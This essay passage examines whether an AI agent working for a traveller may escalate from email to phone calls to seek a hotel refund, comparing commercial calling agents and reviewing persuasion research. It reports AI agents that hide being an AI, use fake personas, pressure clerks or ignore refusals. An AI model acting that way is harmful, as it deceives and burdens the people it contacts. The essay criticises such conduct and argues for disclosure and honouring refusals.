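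Businesses can use agents too. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting eligible American online businesses build an agent that answers customers' questions from information the business supplies, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, a Filipino edition of its release notes. If the traveller's agent reached such a system, it would use hardly any staff time and make nobody feel awkward, so most of the case against pressure would no longer apply. But a small hotel may not have one, and a person will probably still have to decide whether to grant a refund that departs from the hotel's policy.

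### How recipients respond

Some recipients have already stopped listening to agents, including the businesses that hung up on Muse. Hanging up saves the clerk's time, but it also turns away good requests, including those from customers who use an agent because they cannot easily use a telephone.

Email shows how a channel can reach that point. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* describes a British public relations firm, Movchan Agency, that pitched stories to journalists under the names of more than a dozen people who did not exist. One freelance journalist found dozens of the pitches in her inbox. Dimitri Masin, the chief executive of one of the agency's clients, guessed that about 70% of the unsolicited email he receives is AI-generated outreach from fake identities. An agent that announces itself is much more honest, but someone with an inbox like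 his has good reason to ignore email from strangers, including the traveller's.

As more people ignore email, more honest requests go unanswered, and agents have better grounds for trying the telephone. If enough agents call, clerks may start ignoring calls for the same reason. Tech.eu also points out that a recipient misled by an invented person has nobody to hold responsible. An agent that gives its user's name and a way to reach her avoids that problem, but it still adds to the number of requests.

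### Human callers press too

Guests and human assistants call hotels after a refusal every day, often with nothing new to say, and few people think this is seriously wrong. If the argument against pressure rules out the agent's call, it seems to rule out theirs too.

Opponents could accept this. A guest who phones to repeat a request the hotel has understood and refused is relying on the clerk's discomfort, and perhaps we overlook it because the harm is small. Most opponents would rather point to differences between human and AI callers.

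A guest who waits on hold for fifteen minutes gives up her own time, which suggests to the clerk that the deposit matters to her. A manager with some discretion might reasonably take that into account. An agent's call that costs ten cents is much weaker evidence, because the agent would have made it for a guest who barely cared. The difference is smaller when a wealthy guest has an assistant make the call, although she still has to pay for the assistant's time and will not want to spend all of it on $180.

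Fatigue is a reason against repeated calls, though not against a single call. When a teenager nags a parent, both get tired, and the parent can win by holding out. A clerk cannot hold out against software that will call every day for a year. Because she has no reason to expect the calls to end, ten calls from an agent put more pressure on her than ten identical calls from a guest.

The strongest difference is the number of calls that follow from one decision. A guest decides to ring one hotel once, but when Google or Meta decides that its agent should ring after two unanswered emails, it decides for every user and every hotel, so a call centre is the fairer comparison. One call may do no noticeable harm while the policy behind it ties up front desks across the country. No single traveller can see that, but the developer can, and it could limit how often all its agents together ring the same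 number, or combine several guests' questions into one call. A hotel whose guests used Gemini, Muse and Grok Bot would still hear from all three, and none of the companies would know the total number of calls.

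## The case for permission and the same rules in every channel

A conditional view, between letting agents call freely and forbidding them to add pressure, would let an agent change channel if its user has approved the change, the counterparty has not refused, and the agent's conduct stays the same. The traveller's agent could ring the front desk about her $180 only once she had agreed to the call, and it would have the same duties to the clerk who answers as to the one who reads the inbox.

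Her original instruction left open whether the agent had the authority to phone the hotel, and her approval settles that. It does not entitle the agent to override a refusal from the hotel. Because the same rules apply in every channel, the agent also may not do anything by phone that would have been improper in writing.

### What stays the same

In practice, the same-rules principle comes to four rules:

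1. Anyone the agent contacts learns at the start that it is an AI system, whom it acts for and what it wants.
2. A refusal on one channel counts on all of them until the counterparty withdraws it.
3. A promise the agent makes on one channel binds it on the others.
4. If a tactic would be wrong in an email, it is wrong in a call.

The agent owes these duties to the person, not to an address, because only the person has an interest in them. Someone who tells an agent to stop usually wants to be left alone on every channel. If her refusal covered only the address she sent it from, she would have to refuse again on every other channel, and software can find new channels faster than she can close them. Similarly, an agent that writes that it will wait until Friday for an answer breaks its promise if it phones on Wednesday.

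When an agent deals with an organisation such as a hotel, it owes disclosure to each person it contacts, since the night clerk who answers the telephone may not know about an email that a colleague read that morning. But a refusal by one clerk on the hotel's behalf counts as the hotel's refusal. If the day clerk has declined, the agent can't call at night hoping for a more lenient clerk, though it may ask for a manager if the hotel offers guests that option.

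Any limit on attempts should also apply to the hotel as a whole. If a developer allows two attempts on each channel, the agent could make ten across email, text, the front desk, the owner's mobile and public posts. A limit of two attempts per counterparty would stop it after the second.

The rule about tactics is harder to apply when a tactic used on a call has no written equivalent. A distressed voice does have one, since it makes the same appeal as an email describing the traveller as desperate, and both are wrong if she is merely annoyed. But a negotiator may also answer a "no" with a long silence and wait for the other person to fill it, which nobody can do by email. The agent then has to ask why the tactic works. If the silence works because the clerk finds it awkward, it is a form of pressure.

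Applying the same rules in every channel keeps an agent's standards from slipping when it switches, but someone has to set decent standards first. An agent that nags equally by email and telephone is following the same rules in both.

Standards slipped when Google first publicly demonstrated a calling agent. In May 2018 it played recordings of the agent, Duplex, talking to restaurant and salon staff. According to Fortune (2019), Duplex put "ums" into its speech and did not identify itself. After the event raised privacy questions, Google said the assistant would identify itself at the start of a call. The "ums" were much the same trick as an email assistant adding typing errors to pass for human, which few people would defend.

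### Why the same rules can require different behaviour

The same duty can require an agent to do different things on different channels. For example, the agent has a duty to give the clerk time to decide. An email gives her that time automatically, but on a call the agent has to tell her that she needn't answer now and can reply by email.

Disclosure should also suit the channel. In an email, a line near the top is enough, since the clerk can reread it. On the telephone, the agent should identify itself before the clerk starts to help, and again if she transfers the call. Timing and length matter too. A call at three in the morning may wake the night porter, which an email wouldn't do, and six paragraphs on the booking terms are thorough in writing but hard to follow when read aloud.

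A tactic that is wrong in an email is therefore also wrong in a call, but one that is harmless in an email may still be wrong in a call. "Please let me know today" is reasonable in an email, but saying it to a clerk with guests waiting comes close to demanding a decision on the spot. A developer who reused the wording of an email policy for calls could produce an agent that follows every rule and still puts undue pressure on the people it calls. It is safer to base the agent's duties on what the recipient needs, such as time to think and an easy way to say no.

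### How calling products apply the conditions

The calling products on sale in late 2026 apply parts of this view. Google has two. Keverenge notes that Call for Me works on Pixel phones and calls businesses from the user's own number, while Tasks in Gemini is open to far more people. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes the brief that a Tasks user approves before Gemini dials. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published before Meta opened calling to subscribers, covers the agent's permissions in general but has no rules for calls. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the contract for Grok Bot, is the most detailed document, and Hembree's *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (2026) describes how the product works.

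In the comparison below, "not stated" means that these companies' pages and the press accounts give no rule. The company may still apply one.

| | Call for Me | Tasks in Gemini | Muse | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may the agent call? | Businesses | Verified US businesses | US businesses | Only people who have agreed to hear from the user |
| Does the user approve each call? | She asks for the call | She sees the number and the information Gemini will share, and approves the brief | Depends on her settings | Not necessarily; a standing permission is enough |
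| Does the agent say it is an AI? | Yes | Yes, and that the line is recorded | Not stated | It calls itself a "virtual assistant" |
| Can the user watch or take over? | Live transcript, and she can take over at any point | Summary and transcript afterwards | Transcript afterwards | Live transcript, and she can type replies |
| What may the agent not do? | Not stated | Pay, give a card number or go outside the brief | Not stated for calls | Marketing, mass calls, fraud, harassment, impersonation or emergency calls |
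| Is there a limit on repeat calls? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No fixed number, though the company may limit calls |

AI Rudder's CALL-E lets other companies' agents make phone calls. In a press release published by Thailand Business News as *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), its makers promise that it will check with the user before each call and afterwards give her evidence of any agreement it reached. This is the firmest commitment to call-by-call approval among the five. But both promises are to the user, and neither covers whom CALL-E may call, whether it identifies itself or how often it may try again.

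Most of the safeguards in the table protect the user as well. Approval, transcripts, the power to take over and the ban on payments keep an agent from spending her money or committing her to something she didn't want. The clerk gets the disclosure and, from Google, a way to opt out. A business can opt out in its Google Business Profile or by asking the system to stop during a call (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*).

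Grok Bot's written terms have the strictest rule about whom it may call. They make no exception for businesses, so read literally, they require the hotel's agreement before a call about the deposit. Yet one of the best-known uses of the product is a call to Comcast's customer service, and the terms make the user responsible for obtaining whatever consent the law and the contract require. The terms are weaker on refusals than on consent, because the provider "may honor opt-out requests" at its sole discretion. A clerk who asks Grok Bot to stop therefore has to rely on the ban on harassment or on the user's good sense.

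The wording of Grok Bot's disclosure is another weakness. Users cannot switch the disclosure off, which is a real protection, but it uses the phrase "virtual assistant", which is also a common job title for a person who does office work remotely. A clerk could hear the phrase and believe she is talking to a human. Gemini says that Google's AI assistant is calling, which leaves much less room for that mistake.

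Accounts of Muse's trial calls are more informative than its launch page. The businesses that hung up had evidently learned that the caller was an AI, though TechSpot does not explain how. When Meta then tried human callers, a spokesman promised "the proper disclosures" before any public release, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, notes that he did not say what they would be or who would receive them.

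None of the products has a stated cap on how often an agent may call the same number. The closest limits are from Bland, whose calling service plugs into Muse. Its plan allows one call at a time, up to 60 minutes per outgoing call, and up to 100 texts a day. These limits apply to the user's total traffic, so they would allow 100 texts to one hotel as well as the unremarkable case of one text each to 100 businesses.

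### The three hotel variants

Under this view, the agent in the silence variant may call the front desk if the traveller agrees. It rings at a quiet hour, identifies itself and asks only whether the emails arrived. If the clerk says the hotel will reply in writing, the agent thanks her and waits.

Under the rule about tactics, the agent still may not contact the owner on his mobile, even though he has refused nothing. While the front desk can still be reached, it would be intrusive to email his personal address about a guest's deposit, and calling his personal phone is no better.

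Once the hotel has answered "we do not refund this", the traveller's approval no longer helps, because the second condition fails. The agent may not repeat the request by telephone, but it may still email a new reason. If the reply looks like a stock response, the agent can ask once by email whether anyone checked this particular booking. The clerk can answer in one line without having to defend the policy aloud.

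Once the hotel says "do not contact us again", the agent stops contacting it on every channel and reports to the traveller. A public post that tagged the hotel would also break the rule, because the tag makes it a message to the hotel. The traveller can still dispute the charge with her card issuer.

### Does the user's approval help the hotel?

Critics who dislike pressure say that the first condition protects the traveller, when the clerk is the one who needs protection. The traveller wants her $180 back and bears almost none of the burden of a call, so she has little reason to refuse. If she approved ten calls, they would be no easier for the clerk.

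One of Google's own examples supports them. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, asked Gemini to book a service for his family's car. Gemini called the two nearest dealerships at once, waited on hold and had an appointment in his calendar in under five minutes. Woodward had approved the errand, and Gemini disclosed that it was an AI. But he needed only one appointment, so the other dealership gained nothing from any time its staff spent on the call.

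Defenders reply that the other two conditions protect the counterparty and that approval was never meant to. Approval still helps indirectly, because it ties a named person to the call, and a user who sees the number before Gemini dials may notice that it is somebody's mobile.

This reply leaves a gap, because the hotel can refuse a call only after the phone has rung. A rule requiring agents to get the counterparty's permission first could close that gap. Meta already has such a rule for businesses that want to call people through WhatsApp. According to ChakraHQ, a business needs the person's explicit consent and may ask for it only once in 24 hours and twice in a week. If the traveller's agent needed the same consent from the hotel, though, the hotel could block every call by leaving its email unread.

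It would be better to require permission only for private numbers, since a hotel's published number already invites calls from guests. The distinction will matter more if agents start to call people at home. Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, found signs in unreleased software that Google was working on Gemini calls to friends and family, with a way for them to opt out. If private numbers require permission, an opt-out would be too weak for strangers, because the first call would already have intruded. The limit of two requests a week is worth copying even for businesses.

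An opt-out also has to cover what the person meant by it. Google tells businesses that opt out of its automated calls that they may still get occasional manual calls to confirm their details. To opt out of calls that map its telephone menu, a business has to leave a separate voicemail at a California number. These calls serve different purposes from a call about a guest's request, but a hotel manager who has said "stop calling us" may reasonably think she has opted out of them all.

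### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

People who favour persistence object that an agent that asks before every step hands the work back to the traveller in small pieces. Asking may not even give the traveller control, given OpenAI's warning about automatic approval.

The best reply is that she can approve a plan instead of each step. She might allow two emails and then one call to the front desk, during office hours, and tell the agent to stop at any refusal. It would ask her again only before going beyond that plan. Tasks in Gemini already works roughly like this. In an example from GeekRadar, a user who asks for a table at seven can say in the brief that half past seven is also fine, and Gemini can accept the later time without asking. If the restaurant requires a card deposit, Gemini cannot pay it and returns the decision to the user. Earlier versions of Duplex needed substantial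 new training examples for each line of business. The current one can work from a written description of the job that includes the acceptable alternatives, which makes it practical to approve a plan in advance.

The Comcast call shows how little this can interrupt the user. Hembree relates that the technology creator Peter Yang had Grok Bot negotiate his internet bill. By Yang's account, it spent about 25 minutes on the line, turned down three upsells, and used a competitor's offer to get a lower price, saving him nearly $500 a year. It stopped once to ask for his approval, before accepting the final terms.

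How often an agent should ask depends on how likely the user is to object and how much a mistake would cost her. Suppose that answering a question takes the traveller half a minute, worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour, and that an unwelcome call would cost her $10 in goodwill with the hotel. If there is a 1% chance that she would object to a call to the front desk, asking saves her 10 cents on average, which is less than her time is worth. At 5%, it saves her 50 cents, so the agent should ask. If there is a 50% chance that she would object to a call to the owner's mobile, asking saves her $5. A sensible agent therefore asks more often as the channel becomes more intrusive. This calculation counts only the traveller's costs, so the rules that protect the hotel cannot depend on it.

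A permission can also be too broad. Bland notes that permissions in Muse can last for a task, for a site or for future actions, and that users who want to confirm each call have to configure this. Permission for the task fits the conditional view well, but permission for all future calls does not, because the user cannot have considered hotels and clerks she has yet to deal with. Under Cursor's terms, which go further, the customer authorises even actions that Grok Bot starts on its own within the access she has granted. The terms also require her to use appropriate human review before permitting external communications, and describe the approval controls as "aids only". A bot that one user built on the same platform is at the cautious extreme. Bryan's instructions in *PhoneZero Operator* require it to plan first, wait for an explicit yes, make one call and report what a live person said.

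The user's approval also has to cover who makes the call. According to Stanciuc, when Meta tested human callers, it switched the option on for half its employees and let them opt out. Some employees warned that sensitive information could unintentionally reach the call-centre contractors. Meta had stressed at launch that each Muse runs on its own secure virtual machine. A user who agreed to let that software phone her clinic has not agreed to let a contractor tell the clinic her symptoms.

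### Where the three views part

The disagreements among the three views turn largely on four questions, most of them open to evidence:

1. Do richer channels work by reason or by pressure? If a call succeeds mainly because it reaches people who missed an email or misread it, agents should call more readily. If it succeeds mainly because refusing aloud is awkward, the case against calling grows stronger, and a call made under the conditional view should ask for less.
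2. Does an AI gain the same advantage from a call as a human being does? Clerks who feel free to hang up on a machine are under little pressure from it, but the traveller also gains little by having it ring.
3. How far does a refusal reach? A "no" by email might cover one request, one channel or all further contact, and the conditional view needs an answer before an agent can tell whether its second condition holds.
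4. Do agents keep their rules when something blocks them, and when they speak instead of writing? Of the three views, the conditional one depends most on this. The traveller may approve one polite call that ends at the first refusal, but her approval protects nobody if the agent then makes a different kind of call.

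## Do people agree more readily by phone or in person than by email?

People are much more likely to do a small favour when asked in person than by email, and a phone call falls somewhere in between. The effects are smaller in studies that check what people do afterwards, and a hurried call from a stranger has almost no effect. Humans made all the requests in these experiments.

### Asking strangers and friends

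In Roghanizad and Bohns's *Ask in Person* (2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a personality questionnaire. Some students approached people on campus, and others emailed a closely matched script to addresses from the university directory. An average of 7.15 of the ten people agreed in person, compared with 0.21 by email, so asking in person was 34 times as effective.

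That ratio is based on very few people. Nineteen students sent 190 emails, and an average of 0.21 in ten means that only four recipients filled in the questionnaire. The number of emails was small because the university's ethics board, worried that students were spamming other students, halted the experiment. An unopened email also counted as a refusal, so the ratio mixes failure to reach people with failure to persuade them. The traveller's agent faces the same ambiguity when the hotel doesn't reply.

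Their follow-up experiment comes closer to separating the two. After people agreed to complete a short questionnaire for $1, 60 requesters asked them to correct a document as well, for no pay. Everyone who answered had evidently seen the request. In person, 78% agreed to the unpaid task, compared with 35% by email, so the in-person advantage fell from 34-fold to a little over twofold. The email figure is uncertain because only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers drew repeatedly from those 44 to simulate a full sample. People who answer such an email may also be unusually obliging, in which case the true gap is wider.

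Before the first experiment, the requesters expected about half of the strangers to agree, whether they asked in person or by email. More agreed in person than they expected, and far fewer agreed by email.

Roghanizad and Bohns later ran experiments in which 490 people asked friends to proofread half a page of text. A Cornell University news release, *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), gives the number of friends asked as 1,490. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes how the researchers first assigned each requester one of five ways to ask and had them predict how many of five friends would agree. *Workers are underestimating the power of in-person communication* (Shine, 2022) reports the results for the 144 requesters in that experiment.

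| How they asked | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | About 90% | About 80% |
| Video call | About 85% | 57% |
| Recorded video message | About 85% | About 40% |
| Audio call | About 70% | 44% |
| Recorded audio message | About 75% | 49% |

A friend who receives a recorded message can think about it and refuse later without anyone listening. If the awkwardness of refusing on the spot explained everything, live calls should do much better than recordings. Video calls did, but audio calls did slightly worse than audio messages. With only about 29 requesters for each method, both differences may be unreliable.

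In another experiment, the researchers compared email with audio and video calls. Bohns told Fast Company, in remarks excerpted by beSpacific, that the calls were 86% more effective. For example, if 30 out of 100 emails got a yes, about 56 out of 100 calls would. This result is the most relevant of these to an agent choosing between an email and a call, although a friend is more likely than a hotel clerk to open the email and trust the sender.

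Outside experiments, comparisons of phone and email are harder to interpret. Researchers who needed veterinary records from dog owners got more of them by phone, according to *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data*. But only 33% of the owners had permitted phone contact, compared with 91% for email, and people who allow calls may be more helpful anyway.

### What people do after they hang up

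It is easy to say yes on the phone if the favour comes later. To test whether people follow through, political scientists have urged them to vote and then checked public records to see if they did. Alan Gerber and Donald Green began the modern series of these experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election.

*The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes an experiment with more than 29,000 registered voters. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive a home visit, up to three letters, a 30-second phone call, some combination of these, or nothing. Visits raised turnout by 8.7 percentage points among the people canvassers reached, and each letter raised it by half a point. The calls, from a commercial phone bank, had no detectable effect, even though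 callers used the same arguments as the canvassers.

Calls also did poorly outside New Haven. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2016) reviews a much larger 2002 test in which two commercial phone banks called 60,000 people in Iowa and Michigan. The calls produced about one extra vote for every 280 people the phone banks spoke to.

In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen re-analysed 240 American experiments. Their results depend heavily on whether one counts only the people a campaign reaches or everyone it tries to reach. The table below gives their averages for low-profile elections, such as primaries and local races. For visits and live calls, the last column is the effect on people reached multiplied by the share a campaign can realistically expect to reach.

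| Type of contact | Extra votes per 1,000 people reached | Share reached | Extra votes per 1,000 people tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | 46 | 25–30% | 11–14 |
| Call from a volunteer | 36 | 10–12% | About 4 |
| Call from a paid caller | 17 | 6% | About 1 |
| Recorded call | Not measured | Not measured | About 6 |
| Text from an unfamiliar sender | Not measured | Not measured | About 6 |
| Ordinary letter | Not measured | Not measured | About 5 |
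| Letter that applies social pressure | Not measured | Not measured | About 25 |

The figure for recorded calls comes from only five experiments, and many of the experiments with live calls are old. In national elections, where voters hear from many campaigns, the effects were between a third and three-quarters smaller. Email was less effective than any method in the table. Gerber and Green describe thirteen experiments in which emails to almost a quarter of a million people had negligible effects, even when a fifth or more of the recipients opened them. In a separate test, emails from the official registrar of voters slightly raised turnout, but identical emails from a nonpartisan group did not.

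A hotel normally answers its front-desk phone, so the column for people reached is the better guide to what a call there might achieve. The owner, like a voter, may well ignore a call to his mobile from an unknown number, and the agent would then have intruded on him for nothing.

Voting also differs from paying a refund in its timing. A voter who promises a caller that she will vote still has to go to the polling station on her own, after any awkwardness has worn off, whereas a clerk can issue a refund during the call. If the clerk does, the agent benefits fully from whatever made her agree, including any pressure. If she only promises to pass the request on, the voting experiments suggest that the agent shouldn't expect much from the promise.

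### Why an impersonal call does so little

Commercial callers have little reason to hold a conversation. Gerber and Green explain that phone banks are paid for the number of people they reach, not for the votes they produce, and that a caller can complete around fifty calls an hour, which leaves little more than a minute for each. People also learn almost nothing new from the calls, since most voters already know there is an election, and simple reminders have negligible effects even when they come from organisations voters trust.

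Ha and Karlan (2008), in *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, tested whether a better script would make calls more effective at raising turnout. In 2004, they had one commercial phone bank call voters in North Carolina and Missouri with scripts of different lengths. A standard appeal raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point among the people it reached. A longer version, with two exchanges between caller and voter instead of one, raised it by 3.3 points, or 2.3 after the researchers adjusted for past voting and other characteristics. A still longer script, which also asked people to get their neighbours to vote, raised it by only 1.3 points before adjustment. Voters who were called about seat belts instead voted at about the same rate as those who received no call, which suggests that a call alone did not raise turnout.

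How the caller speaks matters too. In an experiment by Mann and Klofstad that Gerber and Green review, four phone banks each used the same chatty script with more than 100,000 voters. The two that specialised in political or fundraising work raised turnout by 0.9 and 1.4 points among the people they spoke to. The two general-purpose firms raised it by only 0.2 points.

Phone calls can be effective even when the callers are paid. *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* (Nickerson, 2006) draws on eight volunteer campaigns to argue that even brief calls work if they are personal enough. Volunteers usually outperform professionals, but *Quality Is Job One* (Nickerson, 2007) reports the reverse in an experiment with over 100,000 people. Professional callers with unhurried, interactive scripts were effective, while volunteers were not. According to Gerber and Green, the professionals gained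 one vote for every twenty people they spoke to in the final week, though their earlier calls had no apparent effect.

Written messages can apply pressure too. The letters at the bottom of the table above work by threatening people's reputations. In a 2006 experiment in Michigan, for example, researchers sent households their own voting records and their neighbours'. For every thousand people a campaign tries to reach, letters that apply social pressure gain about twice as many votes as home visits and five times as many as ordinary letters. An agent that emailed the hotel's owner to say it would tell future guests about the unpaid deposit would be using a similar tactic without changing channel.

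### Trust, attention and discomfort

In Roghanizad and Bohns's follow-up experiment, people approached in person reported more trust in the requester than those emailed (5.66 against 4.37 on the researchers' scale), more empathy (4.63 against 3.96), and more discomfort at refusing or imagining refusing (3.35 against 2.98). The largest difference was in trust. An email from a stranger can look like a scam, which the requesters had not considered because they knew they were honest. They did foresee that refusing would be harder in person.

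The researchers' statistical analysis explained why the requesters' predictions were wrong, but it didn't establish whether people said yes because of trust or discomfort. Discomfort may have contributed to the answers even though the requesters had anticipated it. In the Cornell release about the later experiments, Bohns said that people agree to things they would rather not do "because they feel bad saying 'no' in the moment". Reynolds notes that those experiments can't distinguish awkwardness from a feeling of warmth or connection.

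Whether trust is a good reason to agree depends on where it comes from. A clerk who trusts the agent because it can answer questions about the booking has gained evidence from the call that the claim is genuine, but she has learned nothing about the deposit if she trusts it only because it sounds pleasant.

In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly presented an easy or a difficult version of an argument in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The difficult version was most persuasive in writing, where people understood more of it, while the easy version was most persuasive on video. In later work, they found that a likeable speaker persuaded people more on tape than in writing, and an unlikeable speaker persuaded them more in writing. Speech and video draw attention to the speaker and away from the argument.

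An agent should therefore use email for a claim that depends on how two clauses in the booking terms fit together. A phone call suits a simple question, such as whether the hotel received the emails. An agent that makes a complicated or weak case by phone is relying more on how it comes across than it would by email.

Nicholas Epley and his colleagues have found that hearing people's voices also makes them seem more human. In one set of experiments, participants heard or read someone's explanation of a political opinion they disagreed with, and those who heard it judged the person to be more thoughtful. In another, Kumar and Epley had people get back in touch with an old friend. Those who phoned felt more connected than those who emailed, and the calls were no more awkward, though people had expected them to be. This is a more favourable account of why calls work. A clerk who has read two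 emails about booking 4471 may see the traveller as a case number, and hearing her voice may lead the clerk to consider her request more fairly.

Seeing a face may add less persuasive power than one would expect. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* counts video calls as face-to-face because each person can see the other. But in the proofreading experiments, requests by video call did much worse than requests in person and had no clear advantage over audio requests. Being in the same place seems to matter in itself, and an agent can't achieve that by making a call.

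### Would people rather not be asked?

People may agree to a request because they are glad to help or because they want the conversation to end. Economists have separated these motives by giving people a chance to avoid the request. People who give only because they find it hard to refuse would be expected to avoid a fundraiser's visit, while those who enjoy giving would welcome it or at least not avoid it.

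DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, applied this idea to 7,668 households near Chicago. Fundraisers went door to door for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or a little-known out-of-state charity. Some households had no warning, while others got a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier stating the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

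Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because some willing donors made sure to be home while reluctant ones avoided the visit. The box reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all the lost donations were $10 or less.

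Other explanations are possible. Some people might have wanted to donate without spending time talking on the doorstep, but they could have given by post or online, and only one household out of 7,668 did. The flyer might also have made the charities look less reputable, but that would not explain why the larger donations held up.

#### Putting a price on refusal

To estimate what the visits cost people, the researchers built a model of someone facing a fundraiser. Leaving out donations by post, the person's wellbeing is

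*u*(*W* − *g*) + *a·v*(*g*) − *s*(*g*)

where *W* is wealth and *g* is the gift. The first term is the value of the money the person keeps. The second is the satisfaction of giving, which depends on altruism, *a*. The last term, *s*(*g*), is the social-pressure cost. It is highest for someone who gives nothing, falls steadily as the gift grows, and reaches zero at some respectable amount. Someone who isn't at home pays no such cost.

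Suppose refusing feels as bad as losing $3.75, and a $10 gift removes that feeling, so each dollar given relieves 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort. Someone who doesn't care about the hospital would still refuse, because he would be giving up a dollar for 37.5 cents' worth of relief. But someone who gets 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving a dollar would keep it if nobody asked and give it if a fundraiser did, because the satisfaction and relief together are worth more than a dollar. In this example, pressure works on people who are already partly willing to give.

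The discomfort is hard to measure in dollars. The fall in the number of people opening the door shows that many wanted to avoid the visit, but not how badly. So the researchers also asked 11,900 households in the same area to complete a survey lasting five or ten minutes, for nothing, $5 or $10. Some of these households got flyers too. The researchers used the increase in people at home when the payment was higher to work out how much money it takes to change that behaviour. They then chose the values that made the model best match all the results, including door-opening, opt-outs and the size of the gifts.

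The researchers estimated that refusing to give was as unpleasant as losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. People felt worse about refusing the hospital because they liked its cause more. About half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter. Averaged over every household contacted, a visit for the hospital left people $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after expenses, while a visit for the other charity left people 44 cents worse off and raised nothing. The researchers note that such campaigns can still do good overall, but only if the charity spends the money very effectively.

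In this model, refusing is also unpleasant, so some of the clerks who turn an agent down will dislike the call as much as those who give in. A record of successful requests omits the clerks who refused.

The $3.75 figure doesn't carry over to a hotel clerk, who is spending the hotel's money, can point to a policy, and may refuse guests several times a day. But in a post for Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers conjectured that their general finding would extend beyond the doorstep to other high-pressure methods, including telephone fundraising, and would explain less about requests by mail.

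Their preferred remedy was to let people opt out, and an agent could do the same. Its second email might say that it will call the front desk on Thursday morning unless the hotel would rather reply in writing. A clerk who reads the email can avoid the call with a one-line reply. If nobody reads it, the agent loses only a couple of days.

#### Avoiding a spoken request

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied the effect of a spoken request for donations. They worked with the Salvation Army, a charity whose volunteers ring bells and collect money outside American shops before Christmas. For four days, they placed bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. The ringers either stayed silent and avoided eye contact, or looked at shoppers and said, "Please give today."

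The spoken request raised the number of donors and the amount given by between 45% and 69%. But when only one entrance had a ringer who spoke, almost a third of the shoppers who would have used it went through another door to avoid the request. Hardly anyone avoided the silent ringer, who was plainly collecting for the same charity. The request contained no information about the cause, so people weren't responding to a new argument.

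Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to empathy instead of social pressure. They compare a shopper who takes the other door to a dieter who stays away from chocolate cake. The shopper knows that a direct request will arouse her sympathy and make her want to give, so she avoids it to control her spending. If so, people who give after being asked may be quite happy they did. They acknowledge that DellaVigna and colleagues' model could also explain the results, assuming a spoken request carries more pressure than a bell.

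The researchers acknowledge flaws in their experiment. Shoppers were also using a side door that nobody had thought to monitor, and the researchers counted 17,622 people passing through the entrances but had only 16 blocks of time to compare. They report that a replication also found significant avoidance, which makes the result more credible than it would be from one experiment alone.

The two explanations have much the same practical consequence for the hotel clerk. Whether a spoken request works through sympathy or discomfort, many people will walk some distance to avoid one, but a clerk whose job is to answer the telephone cannot avoid it.

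### Asking again after silence

The traveller's agent has already sent two emails, but most of these experiments compare calls and emails as a first request to a stranger. They do not test a call to someone who has already ignored an email about the same thing. By then, most people who would agree by email have done so, and a call could affect the rest more or less than it affects people in general.

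Researchers running mixed-mode surveys do switch channels when people don't reply, but they ask people to answer questions, not to give up money. Voting researchers have mostly repeated a request in the same channel. In New Haven, turnout was 42.2% among people who received no contact, 42.6% with one letter, 43.3% with two and 44.6% with three. When Gerber and Green sent up to eight letters the following year, the benefit of each additional letter began to shrink after the sixth. Repeating a request can therefore help a little, but nobody knows whether the later letters worked on people who had missed the earlier ones or on people who had read them.

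Experiments with second phone calls involve people who have already responded. *When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout?* found that a reminder call raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people whom callers had reached before. Offering the reminder during the earlier call, which might have made people feel they owed something in return, did not increase the effect. Gerber and Green describe a 2008 study in which second calls worked when callers asked people who had said they would vote whether they could still be counted on. A large experiment in 2010 did not reproduce that effect.

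Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) ran the experiment closest to a second request after a refusal. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, they studied people who had turned down one request and then received another. More of them agreed than the requesters had expected, which the researchers attributed to the discomfort of rejecting someone twice. A hotel that has refused the traveller by email might therefore agree when her agent calls, to avoid the discomfort of refusing again. Opponents of pressure object to the call for this reason.

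## How persuasive AI is in writing and by voice

In written conversation, AI systems now persuade people better than skilled humans do. It is less clear that speaking by phone makes AI more persuasive to the extent that it does humans. The best field evidence comes from debt collection in China, where an older system with an obviously artificial voice did much worse than human callers.

### AI against expert humans in writing

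*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

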